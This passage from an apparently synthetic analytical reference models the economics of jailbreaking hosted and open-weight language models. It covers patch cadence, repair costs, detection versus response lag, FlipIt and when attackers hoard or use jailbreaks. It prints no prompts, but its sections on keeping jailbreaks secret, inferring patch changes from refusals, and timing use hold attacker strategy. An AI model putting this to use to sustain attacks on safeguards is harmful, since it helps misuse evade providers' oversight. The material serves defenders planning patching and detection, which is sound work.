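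Allodi and colleagues also assume that keeping an exploit working costs almost nothing, and they say their results might change if it cost more. For a jailbreak on a frequently patched service, repeated repairs could account for most of the attacker's spending.

### Patching one computer at a time

The table compares a flaw in software that people install with a jailbreak on two kinds of model.

| | Installed software | Hosted model | Downloaded open-weight model |
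|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the fix | Each user or organisation | The provider | Whoever runs the copy, if they choose to |
| Exposure after the fix | Falls as people install it | Ends at once on the patched service | Continues on every copy that nobody replaces |
| Who controls the target | The victim | The provider | Often the attacker |
| What publication after the fix gives attackers | A way into computers without the patch | Something to try on other services | A method for older copies |

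For installed software, releasing a patch can help attackers because it reveals that older versions have a flaw. Mosk cites earlier research that found more attacks in the short run after both disclosures and patches. Many users don't install the patch right away, and attackers can look for them. Blessing and colleagues treat their 4.18 years as a lower bound because a flaw remains exploitable on any computer whose owner hasn't updated.

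When a provider patches a hosted model, customers of the patched service don't have to install the fix, so an attacker can't look for ones who forgot to. Studying the fix may still teach the attacker how to reword the jailbreak. The remaining targets are older snapshots, the products built on them and other developers' models.

While one universal jailbreak works on a hosted model, a second adds nothing, just as a second exploit for the same software version adds nothing in Allodi's model. But when the provider blocks the first and the second still works, the attacker regains access to the whole service at once. An attacker therefore has more reason to keep a spare jailbreak than a spare software exploit, provided the spare doesn't depend on the same idea as the first.

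Open-weight models are closer to computers that nobody patches. In Allodi's formula, λ is zero for a copy that its owner never replaces, so a jailbreak loses none of its usefulness on that copy. The comparison works best for a company that runs a chatbot on a downloaded model, because outsiders can keep using an old jailbreak on it until the company upgrades. Companies will upgrade at different times, as they do with other software.

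The comparison with software exploits works less well for attackers who run the model themselves. An attacker exploiting ordinary software needs a victim who has failed to update, but an attacker using an open model can choose the old version, and nobody else's precautions reduce the exposure. The jailbreak then loses value only as the model becomes obsolete.

### Does use rise before value falls?

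Publishing a jailbreak is more like publishing finished exploit code than like disclosing a flaw. Someone who reads about a software flaw may still have to write code to exploit it, and the Zero Day Clock is meant to measure that delay. In research that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, only 3,164 of 75,807 recorded flaws, about 4%, had public exploit code. A published jailbreak prompt is ready to paste, so readers can use it within minutes.

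This suggests that use should rise sharply after publication and then fall when the provider patches. Suppose ten people share a jailbreak privately and each sends 20 requests a day. The "Anarchy" prompts circulated for 142 days before they reached Reddit, and in that time the ten people would send 28,400 requests. If somebody then posts the jailbreak publicly and 1,000 people use it at the same rate, they pass the private total on the second day. If the provider takes 19 days to block it, they send 380,000 requests.

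Publication hurts the ten original users, because the jailbreak might have lasted longer if they had kept it to themselves. The other users gain 19 days of access. Publication can therefore shorten a jailbreak's life and still increase the harm it does. But if the provider receives a private report and fixes the jailbreak before publication, the other users get almost nothing from the patched service. When a software company fixes a flaw before publication, attackers can still exploit it against users who are slow to update.

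The jailbreak studies by Shen, Chu, Takemoto and their colleagues don't show whether use follows this pattern, because they measured how long people shared prompts and how often the prompts worked, not how many harmful requests people sent with them. FAR.AI's and AISI's tests measured what it takes to find a jailbreak. The predicted rise is inferred from software, where the evidence is mixed.

Providers could check their own logs, much as Bilge and Dumitras used Symantec's, to see whether a jailbreak's use changes after it becomes public. A provider could search stored requests for the jailbreak's wording and count the uses on each day before and after publication. It would have to apply the same detector to the whole period, because a detector that improves after publication would make use seem to rise even if it hadn't. The provider would also need old enough records. Anthropic keeps Fable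 5 customers' data for 30 days, while the average attack in Bilge and Dumitras's study had gone on for 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw.

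## How does patch cadence change an attacker's return?

More frequent patching gives an attacker less time to recover the cost of finding a jailbreak. That can make an expensive jailbreak a bad investment, but it hardly affects attackers who can cheaply repair a broken jailbreak or who copied theirs from a forum. The model in this section is original to this reference. Nobody has fitted it to data, and its inputs are invented except for two discovery costs from FAR.AI's tests.

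### Expected life and break-even

Suppose a provider patches its service every T days, and each patch has a chance q of stopping a given jailbreak, whatever happened at earlier patches. On average it takes 1/q patches to stop it. An attacker who finds the jailbreak just after a patch can therefore expect to use it for

T/q days.

An attacker who finds it at a random time has, on average, only half an interval left before the next patch, so the expected life is shorter by T/2:

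T(1/q − 1/2) days.

If a working jailbreak is worth v dollars a day and costs F dollars to find, the attack is profitable on average when v times the number of days the jailbreak is expected to work exceeds F.

Suppose v = $100 a day, q = 0.5, and the attacker finds the jailbreak at a random time. With patches every 30 days, the jailbreak lasts 45 days on average and earns $4,500. With weekly patches, it lasts 10.5 days and earns $1,050. The table shows these returns after subtracting each of three discovery costs. Timm and colleagues estimated the $278 cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and $14,200 is their lower bound for the models on which their search found nothing.

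| Discovery cost | Average profit, monthly patches | Average profit, weekly patches | Attack stops paying if patches come more often than every |
|---|---|---|---|
| $278 | $4,222 | $772 | 1.9 days |
| $3,000 | $1,500 | −$1,950 | 20 days |
| $14,200 | −$9,700 | −$13,150 | 95 days |

Only the $3,000 jailbreak changes from profit to loss when the provider moves from monthly to weekly patches. The $278 jailbreak stays profitable, and the most expensive one stays unprofitable. These results depend just as much on v, which nobody outside the attacker's circle knows. If v were $10 a day, weekly patching would make the $278 jailbreak unprofitable.

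An attacker's return on any one jailbreak depends heavily on luck. With monthly patches, the attacker who spent $3,000 needs 30 days of use to break even. In half of attempts, the first patch stops the jailbreak before then and the attacker loses money, even though the attack is profitable on average.

Someone who copies a published jailbreak has an F of about zero, so the attack has a positive return at any patch cadence. Patches limit how much they can do but don't deter them from starting.

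### When q isn't the same for every patch or jailbreak

On GPT-3.5, the June 2023 update stopped almost none of the community prompts and the November update stopped most of them. Uneven patches like these don't change the expected life much if every jailbreak faces the same odds, because the average q is then enough to estimate it. Differences between jailbreaks matter more. Suppose half have a 90% chance of failing at each patch and the other half only 10%. The average q is still 0.5, but under monthly patching the average life rises from 45 days to about 152, because the durable half last so long. The attacker can also learn which kind they have, since nine in ten of the jailbreaks that survive the first patch will be durable.

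Patching more often does little to shorten a jailbreak's life if the provider only spreads the same work over more dates. Suppose it splits each monthly patch into two releases 15 days apart, which together still stop half of all jailbreaks. Each release then stops only about 29% of the jailbreaks still working, and the expected life falls from 45 days to 44. To halve the expected life, the provider would have to make each of the more frequent patches as effective as the old monthly one.

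### Adding repairs

When a patch stops the jailbreak, the attacker can pay a repair cost R to get it working again. A repair comes just after a patch, so it buys T/q days on average. An attacker who keeps repairing gives up only when that expected life falls below R/v days. Until then, the average income after repairs is

v − qR/T dollars a day.

If the attacker has to rerun FAR.AI's search after each patch, so that R is also $278, the profit is about $95 a day with monthly patches and $80 with weekly ones. The provider would have to patch every 33 hours to remove the profit. If a few rewordings are enough to get past a patch and R is $5, it would have to patch every 36 minutes.

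Repairs can also make a losing jailbreak profitable. The $3,000 jailbreak lost $1,950 on average under weekly patching. If each repair costs $278 and adds 14 days worth $1,400, the attacker gains $1,122 per repair and is about $300 ahead after two.

When repairs are this cheap, raising the attacker's repair cost, R, reduces the attacker's return more than patching faster does. If a patch blocks the technique as well as the wording, and the attacker needs $3,000 to find another way in, keeping up with weekly patches costs more than $200 a day and the attacker does better to quit. With monthly patches, the same attacker still makes a profit of $50 a day.

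A patch can also lower R, because it reveals information about the flaw it fixes. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of when to release powerful AI systems, includes this effect for ordinary software. Once a patch ships, an attacker can either build an exploit from a flaw they found themselves or skip the discovery stage by comparing the patched program with the old one to identify the flaw. The attacker gets no patch file for a hosted model, but can often guess what changed from which wordings the service now refuses and which it still answers.

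### Heavy use and the response lag

So far, we have assumed that the attacker's behaviour doesn't affect how long the jailbreak lasts. But on a monitored service, each use may reveal the jailbreak.

Let u be the number of uses a day and d the chance that any one use exposes the jailbreak to the provider. Let h be the daily rate at which something else gives it away, such as a bug report or a forum post, and D the response lag. The provider then finds out after 1/(h + du) days on average, and the attacker carries on until the fix arrives. Expected uses are

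u/(h + du) + uD.

An attacker can average at most 1/d uses before exposure, no matter how fast they work. If one use in 1,000 exposes the jailbreak, that limit is 1,000 uses. The number of uses during the lag has no such limit. The table assumes d = 0.001 and h = 0.02, so an unused jailbreak would be exposed after about 50 days on average.

| Uses a day | Uses before the provider knows | Uses during a 7-day lag | Total | Total with a 1-day lag |
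|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 333 | 70 | 403 | 343 |
| 100 | 833 | 700 | 1,533 | 933 |
| 1,000 | 980 | 7,000 | 7,980 | 1,980 |

Cutting the lag from a week to a day reduces the fast user's total by 75% and the slow user's by 15%. Better detection affects the slow user more: doubling d while keeping the lag at seven days reduces the slow user's total by 21% and the fast user's by 6%. A provider worried about someone quietly asking ten questions a day about a pathogen should therefore spend on better detection, and one worried about automated cybercrime should spend on shortening the lag.

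A $3,000 jailbreak costs the fast attacker 38 cents per use under the seven-day lag and $1.52 under the one-day lag. Whether that difference matters depends on what each answer is worth.

The formula assumes that the fix works and that every use carries the same risk. In practice, a classifier that has missed a jailbreak 50 times will probably miss it the next time too, so d should fall as undetected uses accumulate. The formula also applies the full lag to everything that ends a jailbreak, but a model update that breaks one by accident has no lag, so the totals for slow users are somewhat too high.

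Two recent papers on software flaws reach related conclusions with much heavier mathematics. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws that wait to be found and patched while the number of attackers exploiting them grows. In one of its two models, exploitation stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is below both the defender's discovery rate and its effective patching rate. A defender with a fixed budget does best by balancing discovery and patching. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching but leaves discovery as the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits grows without limit. The slow user in the table is a mild case of this, since most of that attacker's uses come before the provider discovers the jailbreak.

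It also finds that the expected number of exploits can fall when each attacker exploits faster, because this shrinks the population of active attackers. The formula above can't reproduce this result because it has only one attacker, whose total always rises with u.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reports that speeding up attack and defence by the same factor can still increase the rate of successful exploits. A simple version of this result holds for jailbreaks. If u and h double and D halves, the attacker gets the same number of uses from each jailbreak in half the time. If attackers also find new jailbreaks twice as fast, monthly misuse doubles even though the provider has kept pace.

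### When v falls

A jailbreak also loses value as freely available tools catch up with it. If v shrinks at a steady rate g a day and the expected life is L days, the jailbreak is worth approximately

v/(1/L + g).

Suppose v starts at $100 and halves every 90 days, so that g is about 0.0077. Under monthly patching, the jailbreak's total value falls from $4,500 to about $3,350. Under weekly patching, it falls only from $1,050 to about $970, because the jailbreak is usually patched before it becomes obsolete. If v halves every 30 days instead, the value under monthly patching is about $2,200, and the $3,000 jailbreak is no longer profitable even though the provider has changed nothing.

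Obsolescence also limits what a jailbreak can earn, even if nobody ever patches it. At $100 a day with a 90-day half-life, the limit is v/g, or about $13,000, so a jailbreak that cost $14,200 could never pay for itself.

Scarcity makes v high, and the market for software exploits shows this more clearly than anything known about jailbreaks. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the exploit buyer Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone flaws and up to $3 million for Chrome flaws in a public 2024 price list. These prices are for exclusive, working exploits. They rise when a platform becomes harder to break into and can fall when a class of exploit is oversupplied.

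If jailbreaks behave the same way, stronger safeguards raise both F and v, because a working jailbreak is worth more to an attacker who can't get help from any other model. By contrast, FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so a buyer has little reason to pay much for any one of them.

### FlipIt, a game of repeated takeovers

The closest published theory is *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of something such as a password, a cryptographic key or a computer. Either player can take control at any moment, but neither can see who has control until they move. Each player's score is based on how much of the time they hold the resource, minus a fixed amount for every move. With a password, the defender moves by changing it and the attacker moves by stealing the new one.

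Suppose the defender resets the resource at regular intervals and the attacker doesn't know when. The attacker then controls it for at most half of each interval on average. If a takeover costs the attacker as much as k days of control are worth, attacking stops being worthwhile once the defender resets more often than every 2k days. An attacker who learns the schedule can strike immediately after each reset and keep control for the whole interval, so the defender has to reset more often than every k days to deter them.

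Those are the break-even points of the jailbreak model when q = 1. An attacker needs F/v days to recover the cost of a jailbreak, which is expected to last T/2 if an uninformed attacker finds it at a random time and T if an informed one finds it just after a patch. For the $3,000 jailbreak, F/v is 30 days, so patches that always worked would drive out the uninformed attacker at any interval under 60 days and the informed one at any interval under 30. If patches work only half the time, those limits drop to 20 and 15 days, so the provider has to patch three times as often as FlipIt would suggest to drive out the uninformed attacker, and twice as often for the informed one.

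Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that a defender should move fast enough to make the attacker drop out, but only if the defender's moves are cheap. Against an informed attacker, the defender keeps a net benefit of 1 − k₀/k, as a share of the most possible, where k₀ and k are the costs of a defender's move and an attacker's move in days of control. If a patch costs the provider the equivalent of ten days of control and the attacker's move costs 30, the provider keeps two thirds. If patches work only half the time, the provider has to patch twice as often and keeps one third. The group thought virtual machines promising because an operator can rebuild one from a clean copy much more cheaply than a physical computer. Similarly, a model provider can retrain a classifier in a day more cheaply than it can replace the model.

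The paper sketches a version of the game in which the attacker can use either a published exploit or an undisclosed one that takes more resources, and the defender can either patch a machine or reinstall its software. Only reinstalling can recover the machine from an undisclosed exploit. Jailbreaks fit this version better than the basic game, except that replacing a model is a less reliable fix than reinstalling software.

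#### Unpredictable patches

A regular schedule does badly in FlipIt against an attacker who knows it, unless the resets come fast enough to drive the attacker out. The group therefore tested random timing. If the defender's intervals follow an exponential distribution, knowing the time since the last reset doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. In simulations, a fixed wait followed by a random one improved the defender's benefit by 15% to 140% over purely random timing.

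This advice probably doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. In the basic game, the attacker doesn't know they have lost control until they move again, which is why random timing helps the defender. A jailbreaker can find out at any time by sending one request. Van Dijk and colleagues noticed the same thing about passwords, since an attacker can test a stolen one by trying to log in. In the jailbreak model, patches at random intervals averaging 30 days would give a jailbreak an expected life of 60 days, no matter when the attacker found it. A regular 30-day schedule gives 60 days to an attacker who times the discovery perfectly and 45 on average to everyone else, so it is at least as good for the provider.

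FlipIt also differs from jailbreaking in that only one player controls the resource at a time, whereas a provider and any number of jailbreakers can use the same model at once. Raising costs enough to drive out one attacker may not drive out the others, who may have a higher v or a free copy of the same prompt.

### Using a jailbreak now or saving it

An attacker who uses a jailbreak risks losing it, and one who saves it may find it broken when it's needed. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, analysed this choice for governments with undisclosed software exploits. They give each exploit two probabilities. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next period if the owner doesn't use it, and stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work if the owner does. The stakes vary from period to period, and the owner uses the exploit whenever they reach a chosen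 threshold. If p is the chance of reaching the threshold, G the average gain when that happens and w a discount on future gains, the exploit is worth

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)].

Their example sets the stakes by rolling a six-sided die, with w = 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence. An exploit with a persistence of 0.1 should be used at once, even for a stake of 1. With a persistence of 1, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. Greater stealth lowers the stake needed to justify using an exploit, because one that survives use needn't be saved.

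Faster patching lowers persistence. If a period is a month and each patch has a 50% chance of stopping the jailbreak, persistence is 0.5 with monthly patches and about 0.05 with weekly ones. Under Axelrod and Iliev's other assumptions, an owner facing monthly patches is almost indifferent between using the jailbreak at every opportunity and skipping those with the lowest stakes, while an owner facing weekly patches should always use it. More frequent patches therefore encourage immediate use over hoarding.

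The same change lowers the jailbreak's value by only about a fifth, from 4.52 to 3.58, compared with more than three quarters in the earlier example, because the attackers want different things. Axelrod and Iliev's owner gets a full payoff from one use, and most of the value lies in the first chance to use it. Weekly patches ruin the business of someone who rents out access to a jailbroken model, since the jailbreak has to work every day, but they matter much less to someone who needs it for one afternoon to get a single set of instructions.

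Attackers also differ in how much their stakes vary. Axelrod and Iliev cite criminals who exploit stolen card details as an example of constant stakes, where the best policy is to use an exploit as soon and for as long as possible. Waiting suits attackers who have rare, very large opportunities and an exploit that would last if unused but fail soon after use. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their exposure by what happens in quiet times, since an attacker may be saving an exploit for a crisis.

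The model fits three of the four historical cases the researchers tested it on. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four undisclosed flaws, so it probably had low persistence, but its designers hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. For such a weapon, the model predicts immediate use when the stakes are high, which is apparently what happened. The exception is China's cutoff of rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China could have kept that option for years but could use it effectively only once, so the model suggests it should have waited for something more important. The researchers chose the cases themselves and judged the probabilities afterwards, so the cases are illustrations more than evidence.

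#### What a spare is worth

The "Anarchy" users who kept their prompts off public sites in 2023 were trying to keep h low. In the formula for expected uses, secrecy helps light users most. If it cuts h from 0.02 to 0.005, someone who sends ten requests a day can expect 667 uses before exposure instead of 333. For someone who sends 1,000 a day, the figure rises only from 980 to 995, because heavy use exposes the jailbreak anyway.

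Patches can break a jailbreak while an attacker holds it in reserve, which limits its value as a spare. Suppose an attacker has two unrelated jailbreaks, each with a 50% chance of failing at every monthly patch. The attacker will have at least one working jailbreak for an average of 65 days, compared with 45 days with only one, so the spare adds 20 days. Finding the second jailbreak immediately after the first failed would instead add 60 days. With weekly patches, the spare adds less than five days. A spare is more useful if the provider patches only the jailbreaks it has seen in use.

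By Axelrod and Iliev's argument, a busy market for exploits should also discourage attackers from saving them. As more people search for undisclosed flaws, someone else is more likely to find the one an attacker is holding and sell it to the target, which lowers its persistence and its price. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which only about 3% to 5% of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years were independently rediscovered, so an unused browser exploit had a persistence close to 1. Jailbreaks built from well-known public techniques are probably rediscovered much more often, but no published study has measured how often.

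### What faster patching costs the provider

Providers have reason not to patch continuously, because patches take work and can introduce bugs. Software administrators have long faced a similar trade-off. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* explains that an administrator who installs a patch too soon may suffer from bugs in it, and one who waits too long may get hacked. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams treat each patch as a shock to both confidentiality and availability, and derive from this when large organisations should patch their computers and networks. For the developers who write patches, Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* summarises a model that adds the losses from attacks to the cost of developing and checking a patch. In that model, releasing a patch earlier isn't always better.

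For a model provider, much of the cost of a hurried patch is wrong refusals. Let C be the cost of each patch, including testing and wrong refusals. Suppose new jailbreaks turn up at a rate of a per day, and each does H dollars of harm a day while it works. The provider's average daily cost is

C/T + aHT(1/q − 1/2),

which is lowest when

T = √[C / (aH(1/q − 1/2))].

If a patch costs $50,000, one new jailbreak appears each month, each does $1,000 of harm a day and q = 0.5, the best interval between patches is about 32 days, at a total cost of roughly $3,160 a day. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the cost of a patch, so cutting that cost to a sixteenth shortens the interval to a quarter, about eight days.

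That calculation leaves out FlipIt's main point, that attackers can give up. If every attacker had to pay $3,000 for a jailbreak worth $100 a day and couldn't repair it, patching slightly more often than every 20 days would drive them all out. The provider would then pay only for patches, at about $2,500 a day, which is less than the $3,160 it pays at the interval that looked best. If the jailbreak were worth $200 a day, the provider would have to patch every ten days, at $5,000 a day, and would do better to tolerate some attacks. Whether deterrence by patching saves money therefore depends on v, which the provider can only guess. For harms such as a biological weapon, the formula isn't much use at any plausible H, because one success may be too many.

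The timing of patches can depend on severity instead of the calendar. *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management* compares rules for organisations that install other companies' patches. It finds that some simple rules are never the best choice and that no single rule suits every system. Depending mainly on set-up and disruption costs, it may be better to patch at fixed times or to wait until the combined severity of the outstanding flaws reaches a limit. Developers could apply the second rule to jailbreaks, now that draft severity ratings for them exist.

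Average response times can also mislead. In *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, Omelchenko (2026) compares organisations that all take 30 days on average to fix a flaw but release fixes on different schedules, and calculates how much attacker adaptation each can absorb before its defences fall behind. Releasing fixes every two weeks instead of continuously reduces that capacity by 1.3%, monthly releases reduce it by 5.2%, and releases every two months reduce it by 17.4%. These figures come from worked examples with invented inputs. He also advises against averaging emergency fixes with routine ones. A model provider that blocks a few notorious jailbreaks within hours and leaves the rest for the next model release could report a short average lag while most jailbreaks lasted for months.

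How long a jailbreak lasts depends on how often the service's operator updates the model, and the operator isn't always the developer. Suppose a developer updates its model weekly, but a company pins its chatbot to a snapshot that it replaces every 90 days. With q = 0.5, a jailbreak lasts 10.5 days on the developer's own service and 135 days on the chatbot. *Security Patch Management* studies this gap between a software vendor and a client firm, and shows that total losses are lowest when the firm's updates are in step with the vendor's releases. Sharing the costs of patching can bring the two into step, but making the vendor liable for damage can't do so by itself unless they were in step already.

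*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body, such as CERT/CC, that gives a vendor a protected period to prepare a patch before the body publishes the flaw. In this model, a vendor left alone typically takes longer to patch than is best for society, so the public body should shorten the period to make the vendor patch sooner. The same deadline could shorten D for jailbreaks, but if a provider missed it, attackers could use the published prompt without having to discover it, and u would rise suddenly. At 1,000 uses a day, each extra day of lag adds as many uses as the attacker could expect to get before being noticed.
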